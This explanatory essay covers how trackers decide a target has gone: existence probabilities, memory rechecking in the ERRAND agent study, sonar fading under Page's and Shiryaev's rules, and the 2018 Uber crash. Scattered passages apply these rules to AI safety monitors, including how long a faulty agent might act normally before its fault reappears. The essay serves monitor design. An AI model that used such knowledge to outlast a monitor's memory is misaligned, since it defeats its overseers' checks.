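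If each scan is reduced to a hit or a miss, the calculation has two steps. Before looking at the new scan, the tracker allows for change:

P(before) = s × P + b × (1 − P)

P is the existence probability after the previous scan. The survival probability, s, is the chance that a target present then is still there, and the birth probability, b, is the chance that one has appeared where there was none. The tracker then applies the evidence by converting P(before) to odds and multiplying them by 14 for a hit (0.70/0.05) or by 0.316 for a miss (0.30/0.95). The track score uses the same evidence, so the only new element is the step that allows for targets appearing or disappearing.

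*Target Tracking Limits in a Dense Clutter Environments* (2023), a simulation study of a related tracker, uses a survival probability of 0.98 and gives zero as the usual birth probability. Zero is reasonable for radar, presumably because a new aircraft gets its own track. The example below uses the same survival probability but a birth probability of 0.001.

The survival probability limits how confident the tracker can be that a target still exists. However good the track's record, the tracker enters each scan with an existence probability of at most 98%, or odds of 49 to 1. A hit multiplies the odds by 14, which gives at most 686 to 1, or 99.85%. The next prediction step lowers the probability to about 98% again. In a long run of hits, the probability after each hit settles at 99.84% within 20 hits and stays there.

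Misses therefore lower the existence probability quickly. From that ceiling, it falls to 93% after one miss, 78% after two, 50% after three, 23% after four, 8.6% after five and 2.9% after six. If the starting odds are even, a track score of −3.0 corresponds to a probability of 4.8%. The track falls below that level at the sixth miss, compared with the 49th when the score is uncorrected.

The next table compares the methods on a track with a perfect record that loses its target. The last two columns give the number of consecutive misses before deletion.

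| Method | After 20 hits | After 200 hits |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected score | 49 | 461 |
| Sliding window of ten scans | 8 | 8 |
| Forgetting factor of 0.9 | 14 | 15 |
| Cap at 6.86 | 9 | 9 |
| Fall of 5 from the peak | 5 | 5 |
| Existence probability below 4.8% | 6 | 6 |

The corrected methods would rank differently under other settings, but track length has little or no effect on the delay for any of them.

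The existence probability has the advantage that its settings describe the world. A survival probability of 0.98 per scan means that a target lasts 50 scans on average, which is only four minutes on an airport radar. If aircraft stay in view for 1,000 scans, or 80 minutes, the survival probability should be 0.999, and the tracker would need nine misses instead of six. A twentyfold increase in a target's expected life adds only three misses to the delay, so a rough estimate of that life may be good enough.

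The birth probability likewise keeps the existence probability from falling too low. If a tracker without one keeps watching an empty gate, 100 straight misses lower the log-odds by at least 115, and reversing that drop takes more than 40 hits. With a birth probability of 0.001, the existence probability never falls below about 0.05%, and three hits bring it back to 80%.

This matters more for an AI monitor than for a radar. A monitor that watches one agent has a single belief about whether the agent has failed, and it cannot start a new track for a later failure. A birth probability of zero would therefore produce stale clearance. The tracking papers do not discuss this use, but the calculation applies directly.

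The designer must still choose the existence probabilities at which the tracker confirms or deletes a track. *Target Tracking Limits in a Dense Clutter Environments* set its confirmation thresholds by experiment. The tracker was first run in 250 simulations without targets, so every track it confirmed was false. The thresholds were then adjusted to allow a false confirmed track on about 20 of 15,000 scans. The tracker deleted a track when its existence probability fell to a third of its starting value.

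### When a real target goes quiet

A tracker that deletes dead tracks promptly will also delete the tracks of some targets that are only out of sight. Petersen and Beard note that the survival probability accounts for targets that are hidden as well as those that have left the area. In practice, the probability that a target exists is therefore the probability that it exists and is visible.

*Domain-Knowledge-Aided Airborne Ground Moving Targets Tracking* (Chai, He and Shin, 2023) shows the harm this can do. It simulates a drone that hovers over roads and tracks four vehicles, scanning once per second. The tracker confirms a vehicle when its existence probability exceeds 0.8 and drops it when that probability falls below 0.2. The sensor detects a visible vehicle on 95% of scans, so a miss is strong evidence that the vehicle has gone. With a survival probability of 0.98, two misses in a row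 would be enough to drop even the best-established track.

Chai and colleagues then blocked part of the view, so that some vehicles disappeared for about six to eight seconds. The standard tracker dropped them. It did not pick them up again when they reappeared, because it assumed that new vehicles could appear only at the ends of the roads. Its assumptions about survival and birth were both reasonable for ordinary traffic, but together they made it lose the vehicles permanently after a short interruption.

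In their modified version, the tracker returns a confirmed vehicle's track to tentative status instead of removing it at once, and keeps predicting the vehicle's position. If a measurement then appears close to the prediction and the existence probability rises above 0.8, the tracker restores the track. Otherwise, it removes the track after a fixed time.

Chai and colleagues tried holding times of 5, 10 and 20 seconds, and measured an error that combines mistakes in the vehicles' positions and in their number. The average error was 6.2 with 5 seconds, 5.4 with 10 and 5.2 with 20. Vehicles sometimes took longer than 5 seconds to reappear. Going from 10 to 20 seconds helped little, and they warn that a very long holding time would let tentative tracks pile up and increase the risk of false confirmations.

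Better predictions helped much more than a longer memory. With a holding time of 20 seconds, the error on the blocked roads was 12.9 when the tracker had no information about the roads. It fell to 5.2 when the tracker used a map to keep each vehicle on its road and heading along it. A vehicle that comes out from behind an obstacle is easier to recognize if the tracker can predict where it will appear.

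A tracker could also use the map to decide how much a miss should count. If the map shows that a stretch of road is out of view, the tracker can set the detection probability there to zero. A miss then carries no evidence, and only the survival probability reduces the existence probability. With a survival probability of 0.98 per second, eight seconds behind an obstacle would lower the existence probability from 99.8% to 85%, which is still above the confirmation threshold.

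An AI monitor could make a similar distinction if it had an estimate of how likely each step was to reveal the problem. For example, steps on which an agent has no access to files would then not reduce a suspicion that it deletes the wrong ones.

### Rechecking instead of forgetting

All these methods wait for evidence to arrive, but a system that can act may be able to seek it out. *ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) applies this idea to the facts stored in an AI agent's memory. The system aims to keep the agent's information up to date so that the agent can finish its tasks. It does not raise alarms or judge the agent's conduct, as a safety monitor would.

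The agent starts with a briefing of 26 facts about a simulated world, all initially true, such as that a path is open or that an item falls in a certain price range. The world then changes without notice, and some of the facts become false. Many of these later become true again, as when a closed path reopens.

For each fact, ERRAND keeps a probability, q, that the fact is out of date. When the agent has no new evidence, q moves towards a long-run level:

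q(after time Δ) = q∞ + (q(now) − q∞) × e^(−κΔ)

Here κ is the rate at which the fact becomes false plus the rate at which it becomes true again, and q∞ is the first of these rates divided by κ. The formula is the continuous-time version of the prediction step for the existence probability. Without observations, the existence probability in the radar example would also drift towards a long-run level, 4.8%. Wu and colleagues relate their method to scheduling web crawlers rather than to radar, but the mathematics is the same.

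Facts in the fastest-changing group become false at a rate of 0.006 per step and become true again at a rate of 0.020. The long-run probability that such a fact is out of date is therefore 23%, and any gap from that level halves about every 27 steps. In a slower group, with rates of 0.002 and 0.0025, the probability rises more slowly but eventually reaches 44%.

When a fact becomes doubtful, the agent can recheck it by going to the right place and looking. This takes actions the agent could have used for its task, so ERRAND estimates the value of a recheck. If the agent is currently using the fact, a recheck helps only if the fact is false, so its value is q, the probability that the fact is false, times the loss from acting on a false fact. If ERRAND has suspended the fact, a recheck helps only if the fact is true, so its value is (1 − q) times the benefit of using it again. ERRAND takes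 the smaller of the two values, which is zero when the fact is certainly true or certainly false and highest somewhere in between. If the loss is three times the benefit, the peak is at q = 25%.

ERRAND multiplies this value by how often the agent needs the fact and how long the answer is likely to stay useful, then divides it by the number of actions required. It orders a recheck only if the result exceeds a threshold, which rises when the budget is running out. ERRAND always uses observations that the agent makes on its way to something else, since these require no extra actions. It also keeps comparing suspended facts with what the agent sees, so that it can restore any that become true again. Chai and colleagues' tracker keeps hidden vehicles in memory for much the same reason.

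Wu and colleagues tested the system with Qwen3-8B, a small language model, over 2,000 steps per run. The table shows the results with a limit of 12 recheck actions per 100 steps. The success figures cover all the steps where rechecking could matter.

| Policy | Success | Steps spent on rechecking | Uses of a stored fact that was out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rechecking | 51.1% | 0% | 43.2% |
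| Perfect filter that hides outdated facts | 53.8% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Random rechecks | 60.8% | 10.6% | 18.6% |
| Rechecks on a fixed timetable | 61.4% | 10.8% | 17.1% |
| Most doubtful fact first | 61.9% | 12.1% | 21.9% |
| ERRAND | 71.9% | 10.9% | 12.2% |

The most informative comparison is with the perfect filter, which used the true state of the simulated world to hide out-of-date facts from the agent without having to check them. It raised success by less than three percentage points, much less than random rechecking did. The agent no longer acted on false information, but it still lacked the facts that had replaced it.

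With no limit on rechecking, ERRAND spent only 11.0% of its steps on it and succeeded 71.4% of the time. The policy that always rechecked the most doubtful fact spent 70.7% of its steps on rechecking and succeeded 67.4% of the time. It wasted much of that effort on facts that the agent would have confirmed anyway in the course of its work.

The system depended heavily on good estimates of doubt. Success fell by 13 points when Wu and colleagues treated confirmations and refutations alike, and by 5 points when they assumed that a false fact never becomes true again. Under that second assumption, q drifts towards 100% for every fact, just as an existence probability with no births drifts towards zero.

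A second simulation compared ERRAND with a policy that rechecked facts on a schedule based on published estimates of how long such facts last. The two did about equally well when facts changed slowly, but when the rate of change rose tenfold, the scheduled policy fell from 68.3% to 46.7%, while ERRAND stayed between 66.5% and 69.7%. A fixed rate of forgetting is therefore risky when the world's rate of change is unknown.

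On the steps where the agent used a stored fact, ERRAND's lead over the most-doubtful-first policy was only 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. With a smaller model, its lead in overall success shrank from 10 points to 2.1. Wu and colleagues also tested only facts that someone else gave the agent, not facts it had learned for itself, which it would tend to confirm more often because it would keep returning to the same places.

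A safety monitor could borrow the idea where an easy and reliable check exists. If a coding agent broke a program 200 steps ago, the monitor can run the program's tests again instead of estimating how far its suspicion should have faded. But no simple test will show whether a user who asked worrying questions last week still means harm, so a monitor of misuse has to rely on a rule for how long to remember.

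## Ending sonar tracks when the target fades

When a sonar tracker stops receiving echoes, it often has no easy way to check whether the submarine it was following has gone or is still there but returning too little sound to detect. Either way, the tracker records a run of misses. The deletion figures for airport radar rest on the assumption that misses are independent, which makes a long run of them strong evidence that the target has gone. That assumption often fails in active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and listens for echoes. Coraluppi and Carthel (2005), in *Distributed tracking in multistatic sonar*, describe fading detection as common in active sonar data.

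In *Multisensor Track Management for Targets with Fluctuating SNR*, Blanding, Willett and colleagues (2009) studied how a tracker should confirm and delete targets with a fluctuating signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the strength of an echo relative to the background. Undersea conditions can suddenly shift a target's detection probability from high to low and back again. The researchers expect similar trouble in radar, where an aircraft reflects less from some angles and obstacles can block the view.

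### Quiet or gone

Blanding and colleagues model the target as switching between a high state, in which a sensor is likely to detect it, and a low state, in which detection is much less likely. The switches follow a Markov chain. This is a hidden Markov model because the tracker receives only hits and misses, not the state.

A deletion rule has to balance true-track life, the average time the tracker keeps a track whose target is present, against false-track life, the average time it keeps a track that has no target. Waiting longer to delete a track lengthens both, so if two rules have the same true-track life, the one with the shorter false-track life is better.

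The calculations below assume one sensor and use made-up values. The sensor detects the target with probability 0.9 when the target is bright (the high state) and 0.1 when it has faded (the low state). The target has a 10% chance of switching state at each scan, so bright and faded spells both last ten scans on average. Over a long period, the target produces a hit on half of all scans. Noise produces a hit on 5% of scans.

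The sonar records a miss on 90% of scans when the target has faded and on 95% when it is absent, so a single miss hardly helps to tell the two apart. The main difference is that a fade ends, so a target that is still there should eventually become bright again and produce several hits close together.

### Counting the hits

The simplest of the three deletion rules that Blanding and colleagues compared removes a track when the last N scans contain K or fewer hits. If K is zero, the tracker removes the track after N misses in a row. The table shows how fading affects that version of the rule. Both targets have an average hit rate of 50%, but the steady target's hits and misses are independent.

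| Misses in a row before deletion | Average track life, steady target | Average track life, fading target | Average survival of a dead track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62 scans | 25 scans | 5.8 scans |
| 10 | 2,046 scans | 74 scans | 13 scans |
| 20 | 2.1 million scans | 609 scans | 36 scans |

Waiting for ten misses instead of five makes the track last 33 times as long for the steady target but only three times as long for the fading one, because one fade can easily cause all ten misses. A designer who tested the rule on steady targets would badly overestimate how well it keeps track of real ones.

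Raising K to one would let the tracker delete a dead track despite a stray noise hit. But a faded target also produces only about one hit in ten scans, so the tracker would delete some real tracks too.

### Page's test

The statistician E. S. Page published his test, also called CUSUM, in 1954. For deleting tracks, the recursion for its running sum, S, is

S(new) = max{0, S(old) + ln [ p(observation | target gone) / p(observation | target present) ]}

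and the tracker deletes the track when S reaches a threshold. The signs are the reverse of those in the track score, so a miss raises S and a hit lowers it.

In the simplest version, every hit has the same value and so does every miss. With an average hit rate of 50%, a miss adds ln(0.95/0.50) ≈ 0.64 and a hit subtracts 2.30. Suppose the threshold is 3 and the sum starts at zero:

| Scan | Observation | Sum before the limit at zero | S |
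|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hit | −2.30 | 0 |
| 2 | Miss | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | Miss | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 4 | Hit | −1.02 | 0 |
| 5 | Miss | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 6 | Miss | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 7 | Miss | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| 8 | Miss | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| 9 | Miss | 3.21 | 3.21: delete |

The limit at zero removes the credit from earlier hits, so a track with a thousand hits can end as quickly as one with ten.

At this threshold, the test behaves almost exactly like deletion after five straight misses, and it would lose the fading target after about 25 scans. A threshold high enough to keep a track through long fades would also keep tracks for a long time after their targets are gone. S rises by about 0.49 per scan on average when the target is gone, and it still rises by 0.35, or 70% as fast, during a fade because the occasional hits are too rare to stop it.

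Kumar and colleagues' monitor for computer-using agents applies the same recursion to a different score. The sonar papers do not discuss AI, but a healthy agent that spends several steps working through a difficulty would raise that monitor's total, much as a fade raises S.

### Why the test loses its guarantee

Page's test is popular, and in 1986 the statistician George Moustakides proved that no other rule with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay. His theorem requires independent observations, with one known distribution before the change and another after it. Under those conditions, past observations don't affect how to interpret the next one, so the rule only needs to store one running sum.

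When a target can fade, how strongly a miss suggests that it has gone depends on the hits and misses before it. After a long run of hits, the target is almost certainly bright, so a miss has a probability of only 0.19 if the target is still there and is 5.0 times as probable if it has gone. After five misses, a target that is still there has probably faded, so the next miss is only 1.17 times as probable if the target has gone. Two tracks with the same S may therefore need different treatment.

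If a designer uses these corrected ratios in Page's test, five misses after a long run of hits add 1.62, 0.61, 0.22, 0.17 and 0.16 to the sum, instead of 0.64 each. These values reflect the evidence more accurately, but the theorem's conditions still don't hold, because the speed at which evidence builds up now depends on whether the target was bright or faded when it disappeared. Page's sum also measures only the evidence for the disappearance time that best fits the data, and the start of every fade looks like a disappearance.

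### Shiryaev's rule

In the early 1960s, the mathematician Albert Shiryaev took a Bayesian approach to the problem. His rule calculates the probability that the change has already happened, given all the observations so far, and raises an alarm when that probability reaches a threshold. The calculation needs a prior, a set of probabilities for when the change will happen, chosen in advance.

The usual prior gives the target the same chance, ρ, of disappearing at every scan. Let R be the odds that it has gone, which is the probability that it has gone divided by the probability that it is still there. At each scan, the tracker updates these odds:

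R(new) = [(R(old) + ρ) / (1 − ρ)] × Λ

The fraction allows for the chance that the target has disappeared since the last scan. The factor Λ is the probability of the new observation if the target has gone, divided by its probability if the target is still there. The tracker calculates the second probability from the whole record. To do this, it keeps a probability that the target is bright, adjusts it for a possible switch before each scan, and corrects it by Bayes' rule after each hit or miss. Fuh and Tartakovsky (2016) note in *Asymptotic Bayesian Theory of Quickest Change Detection for Hidden Markov Models* that this takes little enough computation for a tracker to do it as the data arrive.

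Suppose ρ is 0.02. After a long run of hits, R settles at about 0.0013. The first miss has a Λ of 5.0, so R becomes (0.0013 + 0.02)/0.98 × 5.0 ≈ 0.11, which corresponds to a probability of about 10% that the target has gone. The next table continues the calculation and compares it with one that has the same prior but assumes a steady 50% hit rate.

| Misses in a row | Probability that the target has gone, allowing for fades | Same, ignoring fades |
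|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4% |
| 2 | 20% | 11% |
| 3 | 25% | 22% |
| 5 | 35% | 54% |
| 8 | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | 60% | 97% |
| 15 | 79% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 90% | over 99.99% |

Allowing for fades raises the tracker's estimate of the probability that the target has disappeared after the first miss, because a bright target rarely produces a miss. Later misses raise that probability slowly, because a fade explains them almost as well as a disappearance does. Each further miss favors disappearance by a factor of 1.17. The factor would be only 1.06 (0.95/0.90) if fades never ended, but a target that was still there might have become bright by now.

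After eight misses, one hit lowers the probability that the target has gone from 50% to 22%, and a second hit in a row lowers it to 3%. A single hit could easily be noise or a chance echo from a faded target, but two in a row probably came from a bright one.

If new targets cannot appear on an old track, the existence probability used in radar tracking is one minus Shiryaev's probability that the target has gone. The calculation here differs by splitting "still there" into two states, bright and faded.

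The threshold also has a direct meaning. If the model is right and the tracker deletes tracks when the probability that the target is gone reaches 90%, at most 10% of the tracks it deletes will still have a target. In the example, after a long run of hits, a track would end at the 20th straight miss. Page's threshold of 3 has no such meaning, so a designer would have to find a suitable value by calculation or trial.

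### How the three rules compared

Blanding, Willett and colleagues (2007) found that the counting rule did better than Page's test on fading targets, and that Shiryaev's rule did much better than either. The 2009 study reached the same conclusion about Shiryaev's rule, and both papers call the improvement dramatic.

It may seem odd that a crude count could beat a test with an optimality theorem behind it. The count makes no claim about how much each miss is worth, and its designer can lengthen the window until it covers most fades. The simple form of Page's test treats every miss as fresh evidence, which is the error that fading exposes. (The counting rule has no theorem of its own, so it may do worse on other targets.)

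The advantage of Shiryaev's rule does not depend entirely on a good prior. In the earliest version of the work, *Track management in a multisensor MHT for targets with aspect-dependent SNR*, Blanding, Willett and colleagues (2006) used a variant called the Shiryaev–Roberts test, which treats every moment of disappearance as equally likely, so the designer doesn't have to estimate how long targets stay. For a given true-track life, it removed false tracks sooner than Page's test or the counting rules. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from modeling the fades and adding up the evidence over all possible times of disappearance.

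Mathematical support for these results came later. Shiryaev had proved his rule optimal for independent observations, but Fuh and Tartakovsky explain that finding an exactly optimal rule for dependent data does not seem feasible in general. They proved that Shiryaev's rule is asymptotically optimal for a broad class of hidden Markov models, meaning that its average delay approaches the shortest possible as the permitted probability of a false alarm shrinks towards zero. They confirm that the fading sonar target, one of their examples, meets their conditions. The simulations still matter because the proof gives little information about performance at the 5% or 10% error rates that a designer might accept in practice.

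Their theory also gives a rough estimate of how much delay fading causes. For a small false-alarm probability α, the average delay is about

ln(1/α) / (𝒦 + c)

where 𝒦 is the average evidence that each scan provides after the target has gone, and c is −ln(1 − ρ), the small contribution of the prior. In the example, 𝒦 is about 0.49 for the steady target and 0.11 for the fading one. If the tracker may delete only 1% of tracks too early, the formula gives an average delay of about 9 scans for the steady target and 35 for the fading one. Even the best rule needs this long, because a faded target and an absent one produce such similar data. For the Shiryaev–Roberts test, the corresponding formula leaves out c, which would make the delay for the fading target almost a fifth longer.

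More sensors can shorten the wait if they don't all lose the target at the same time. If four sensors faded independently and each spent half its time in the low state, all four would be in it together only one-sixteenth of the time. Silence from all four would be much stronger evidence that the target had disappeared than silence from one. If the same conditions weakened the echo at every sensor, the extra sensors would help far less.

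### Combining simple rules to confirm a track

Fading also makes it harder to confirm a new track. Blanding and colleagues used a fixed-length likelihood ratio test as their standard. It compares how probable all the hits and misses from a set number of scans are under the fading model and under noise. For any given rate of false tracks, no other test on the same data confirms more real ones.

They compared this test with M-of-N rules and with rules that also require the hits to come from at least C different sensors. In the 2009 study, no single rule met the standard, but two or three rules together came close when the tracker confirmed a track as soon as any one was satisfied.

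A made-up example with four sensors and five scans shows how such a combination can help. Suppose one rule confirms a track if at least three sensors report a hit on the same scan. Noise satisfies this rule 0.24% of the time. If all four sensors see a target well for just one scan, the rule has a 95% chance of confirming the track on that scan. But if only one sensor sees the target well while the other three stay in the low state, the rule confirms the track only 12% of the time.

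A rule that confirms a track when any one sensor reports hits on at least four of the five scans would catch 92% of these one-sensor targets, and noise would satisfy it only 0.012% of the time. Using both rules lets the tracker catch both kinds of target, with a combined false-track probability of about 0.25%. Loosening the original rule from three sensors to two instead would raise the false-track probability to 6.8% and still catch only 76% of the one-sensor targets.

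These combinations are practical because the tracker only has to count. The designer still needs a model of the fades to choose the rules and check how close they come to the best test.

### When the model of the fades is wrong

The comparisons assume that the designer knows the detection probabilities, the noise rate and how often the target switches state. A real tracker would have to estimate them while conditions at sea change. Shiryaev's rule uses these figures at every scan, so errors in them directly affect its decisions.

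In the one-sensor example, the tracker is designed for fades that last ten scans on average, and it deletes a well-established track after 20 straight misses. If fades do average ten scans, about 1.6% of them begin with 20 straight misses. If they average 30 scans, 6.4% do, and the tracker would delete tracks of targets that are still present about four times as often per fade. At each of these deletions, it would calculate a 90% probability that the target had gone.

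A two-state Markov chain could also be the wrong form of model. It assumes that a fade is equally likely to end at every scan, however long it has lasted, but a submarine that turns away and holds its new course might stay faint until it turns again. There may also be degrees of faintness between the two states.

Blanding and colleagues checked their calculations against simulations of a multisensor tracking scenario. Such a check can reveal errors in the calculations, but not whether real targets fade as assumed. Coraluppi and Carthel had also compared models of tracker performance with simulated sonar data that included fading, and reported qualitative agreement.

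To clear a suspicion using Shiryaev's rule, an AI monitor would need similar estimates, especially of how long a faulty agent can behave normally before the fault shows again. The monitor's designer could measure these periods in records of earlier failures. Without such records, a fixed waiting period may be safer than a precise-looking probability based on a guess.

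## Discarded history and delayed braking in the 2018 Uber crash

A sonar tracker can often wait through 20 misses before it drops a target. A car traveling at 45 mph covers 66 feet per second, so its software may have only a few seconds to determine whether an object will cross its path. On March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, although its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly discarded its record of her movement. When it finally detected the danger, it delayed hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm.

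The main source on the crash is the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). NTSB investigators built their timeline from data the car recorded.

### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself north at night in the right-hand lane, with a human operator behind the wheel. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle from the median on the left across the road, where there was no crosswalk.

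The software used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". To predict an object's path, it combined the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, with a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as static.

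| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane | None |
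| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Emergency recognized; braking held back |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Hold ends; alert sounds; gradual slowdown planned |
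| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the emergency only because it was approaching a planned right turn. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### How a new label erased her movement

Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. In radar terms, it started a new track. One possible reason is that a new classification may mean the sensors have picked up a different object, whose path the old positions would not describe.

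In this case, the old positions mattered because together they showed the pedestrian walking across the road. She was in the left-turn lanes 5.6 seconds before impact, entered the left through lane at about 3.9 seconds, and was partly in the car's lane by 1.5 seconds. After most of the label changes, however, the software predicted that she would stay where she was.

The NTSB gives two other reasons for the wrong predictions. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for jaywalking. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only from movement it had observed while continuously classifying the person as a pedestrian.

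Keeping the history might therefore not have been enough. The software classified her as a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so by the end it had more than a second of usable history. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, presumably because the goal it assigned to a bicycle outweighed her sideways movement.

A more stable label would not necessarily have helped either. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), which cites the crash, proposes a test in which software must classify each new object within one second and then keep that class. A looser version requires the right class in at least four of five frames. The Uber software would have failed the strict test, but software that had kept its first label, "vehicle", would have passed while still predicting that she would follow the lane.

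Cooper and Levy (2022), in *Fast or Accurate?*, interpret the crash as a poor trade-off between accuracy and speed. They describe the car as undecided for more than six seconds and argue that it should have slowed down while it resolved the conflict between its sensors. The NTSB's timeline suggests a different problem. The software kept producing definite predictions that the pedestrian was not in the way, so it registered no uncertainty that could have made it slow down.

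Their remedy would have worked if the software had treated the changing labels as a sign of doubt. By 3.8 seconds before impact, the label had already changed several times and the car was about 236 feet away. Braking at 0.3 g, less than half the software's limit, would have stopped it in about 223 feet. But a car that braked for every object with an unstable label might slow down constantly.

### The one-second hold

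Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or increasing the braking force faster than a set limit. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take control.

Uber told investigators that it introduced the hold because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary maneuvers. The NTSB accepted that a brief hold could be reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms were expected. It criticized Uber for combining the hold with another restriction. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard just to make the collision less severe.

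The car slowed from 43.2 to 40.5 mph during the one-second hold, so it averaged about 41.9 mph, or 61 feet per second, and covered about 61 feet. It was about 73 feet from the pedestrian when the hold began and about 12 feet away when it ended.

Stopping within 73 feet would have required a deceleration of 0.85 g. This was above the software's limit but slightly below the 0.92 g that police found the car could achieve on that road. Stopping within the last 12 feet would have required about 4.7 g, which the car could not achieve.

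Removing only the hold would probably not have saved the pedestrian. The software's other rule would still have prevented hard braking, because by the time the software recognized the emergency, its permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. The alert and the gradual slowdown would have started a second earlier. With both restrictions removed, braking as hard and as quickly as the software's limits allowed would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph.

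The hold was also badly suited to real emergencies. It usually began when avoiding a collision already required harder braking than the limit allowed, and the required braking increases as a car gets closer to an obstacle. If the obstacle was still in the car's path a second later, braking within the limit would almost never be enough to avoid the collision, so the software would not brake hard.

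### The operator and the company

The design relied on the operator to act during the hold, but the software did not alert her until one second after the hold began, 0.2 seconds before impact.

Phone records showed the operator was streaming a television show, and video showed her looking down from about six seconds before the crash until about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

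The NTSB also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed to the crash. People are poor at watching an automated system that seldom fails, and this operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one about five months earlier. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings, and it had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

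Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's automatic braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations, it would have slowed the car enough for the pedestrian to get past. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph.

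The NTSB listed two further contributing factors: the pedestrian, who was impaired by drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk, and Arizona did not adequately oversee automated vehicle testing.

Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable (Ryan et al., *What's my role?*, 2024). The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (BusinessLIVE, *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023).

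### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with software that kept an object's history when its classification changed and accounted for jaywalking. Uber had gradually shortened the hold on braking, checking the effects, before removing it completely. The software could now brake to reduce the severity of a crash, and it could increase the braking force four times as fast as before.

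Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking stayed on during autonomous driving. Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that chimed if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. In this simulation, the software recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it, which prevented the crash. But the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the investigation, notes that this version included other changes. The simulation therefore does not show how much difference the retained history made.

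Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the hold, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph. A car braking at 0.71 g stops in about 29 feet from 25 mph, compared with 95 feet from 45 mph. The software therefore had more time to check a hazard before it needed to brake hard, so the result does not show that removing the hold would have been equally harmless at 45 mph.

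### Fitting the delay into the time left

A designer can calculate how long a car can wait before it must brake:

time to spare = (distance to the obstacle − stopping distance) / speed

The table applies this to the crash, assuming the car brakes at 0.71 g. The first two distances come from the NTSB, and the others follow from the recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Distance left | Stopping distance | Time to spare |
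|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 350 feet | 92 feet | 4.0 seconds |
| 3.9 | 243 feet | 94 feet | 2.3 seconds |
| 2.5 | 157 feet | 93 feet | 1.0 second |
| 1.5 | 92 feet | 90 feet | 0.0 seconds |
| 1.2 | 73 feet | 87 feet | −0.2 seconds |

These figures assume that the brakes reach full force immediately. The software limited how quickly it could increase the force, which would have reduced each figure by about another 0.7 seconds.

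If the software had predicted the pedestrian's path 3.9 seconds before impact, it could have waited a second to check the hazard and still stopped in time, but by 1.2 seconds before impact it had no time to wait. It recognized the danger late partly because it had not used her earlier movement, and the hold then added a fixed second regardless of how much time remained.

Some later work on automated driving includes the confirmation delay in this calculation. *Zhuyi* (2022), a model for estimating how fast a car must process its camera images, counts the time needed to confirm an object over several frames as well as the processing time. To avoid false alarms, the pedestrian-safety simulations in *CarlaNCAP* (2025) require the software to detect a pedestrian in three consecutive frames. They count a collision as avoided only if the car can still brake in time after that.

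Designers can apply the same arithmetic to forgetting. *The missing link* (2021) gives the example of a car that processes ten frames per second and is braking for a stopped vehicle. Its tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, which interrupts the braking. The interruption becomes dangerous after five frames, so it takes 14 straight misses, or 1.4 seconds, to create a hazard.

A tracker can also lose a person just when the danger begins. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) describes a crash in which another car struck a pedestrian shortly before a Cruise robotaxi hit her. The robotaxi had been tracking her for 36 seconds, but it dropped the track two seconds before hitting her and then classified her only intermittently. It sent steering and braking commands 0.25 seconds before impact.

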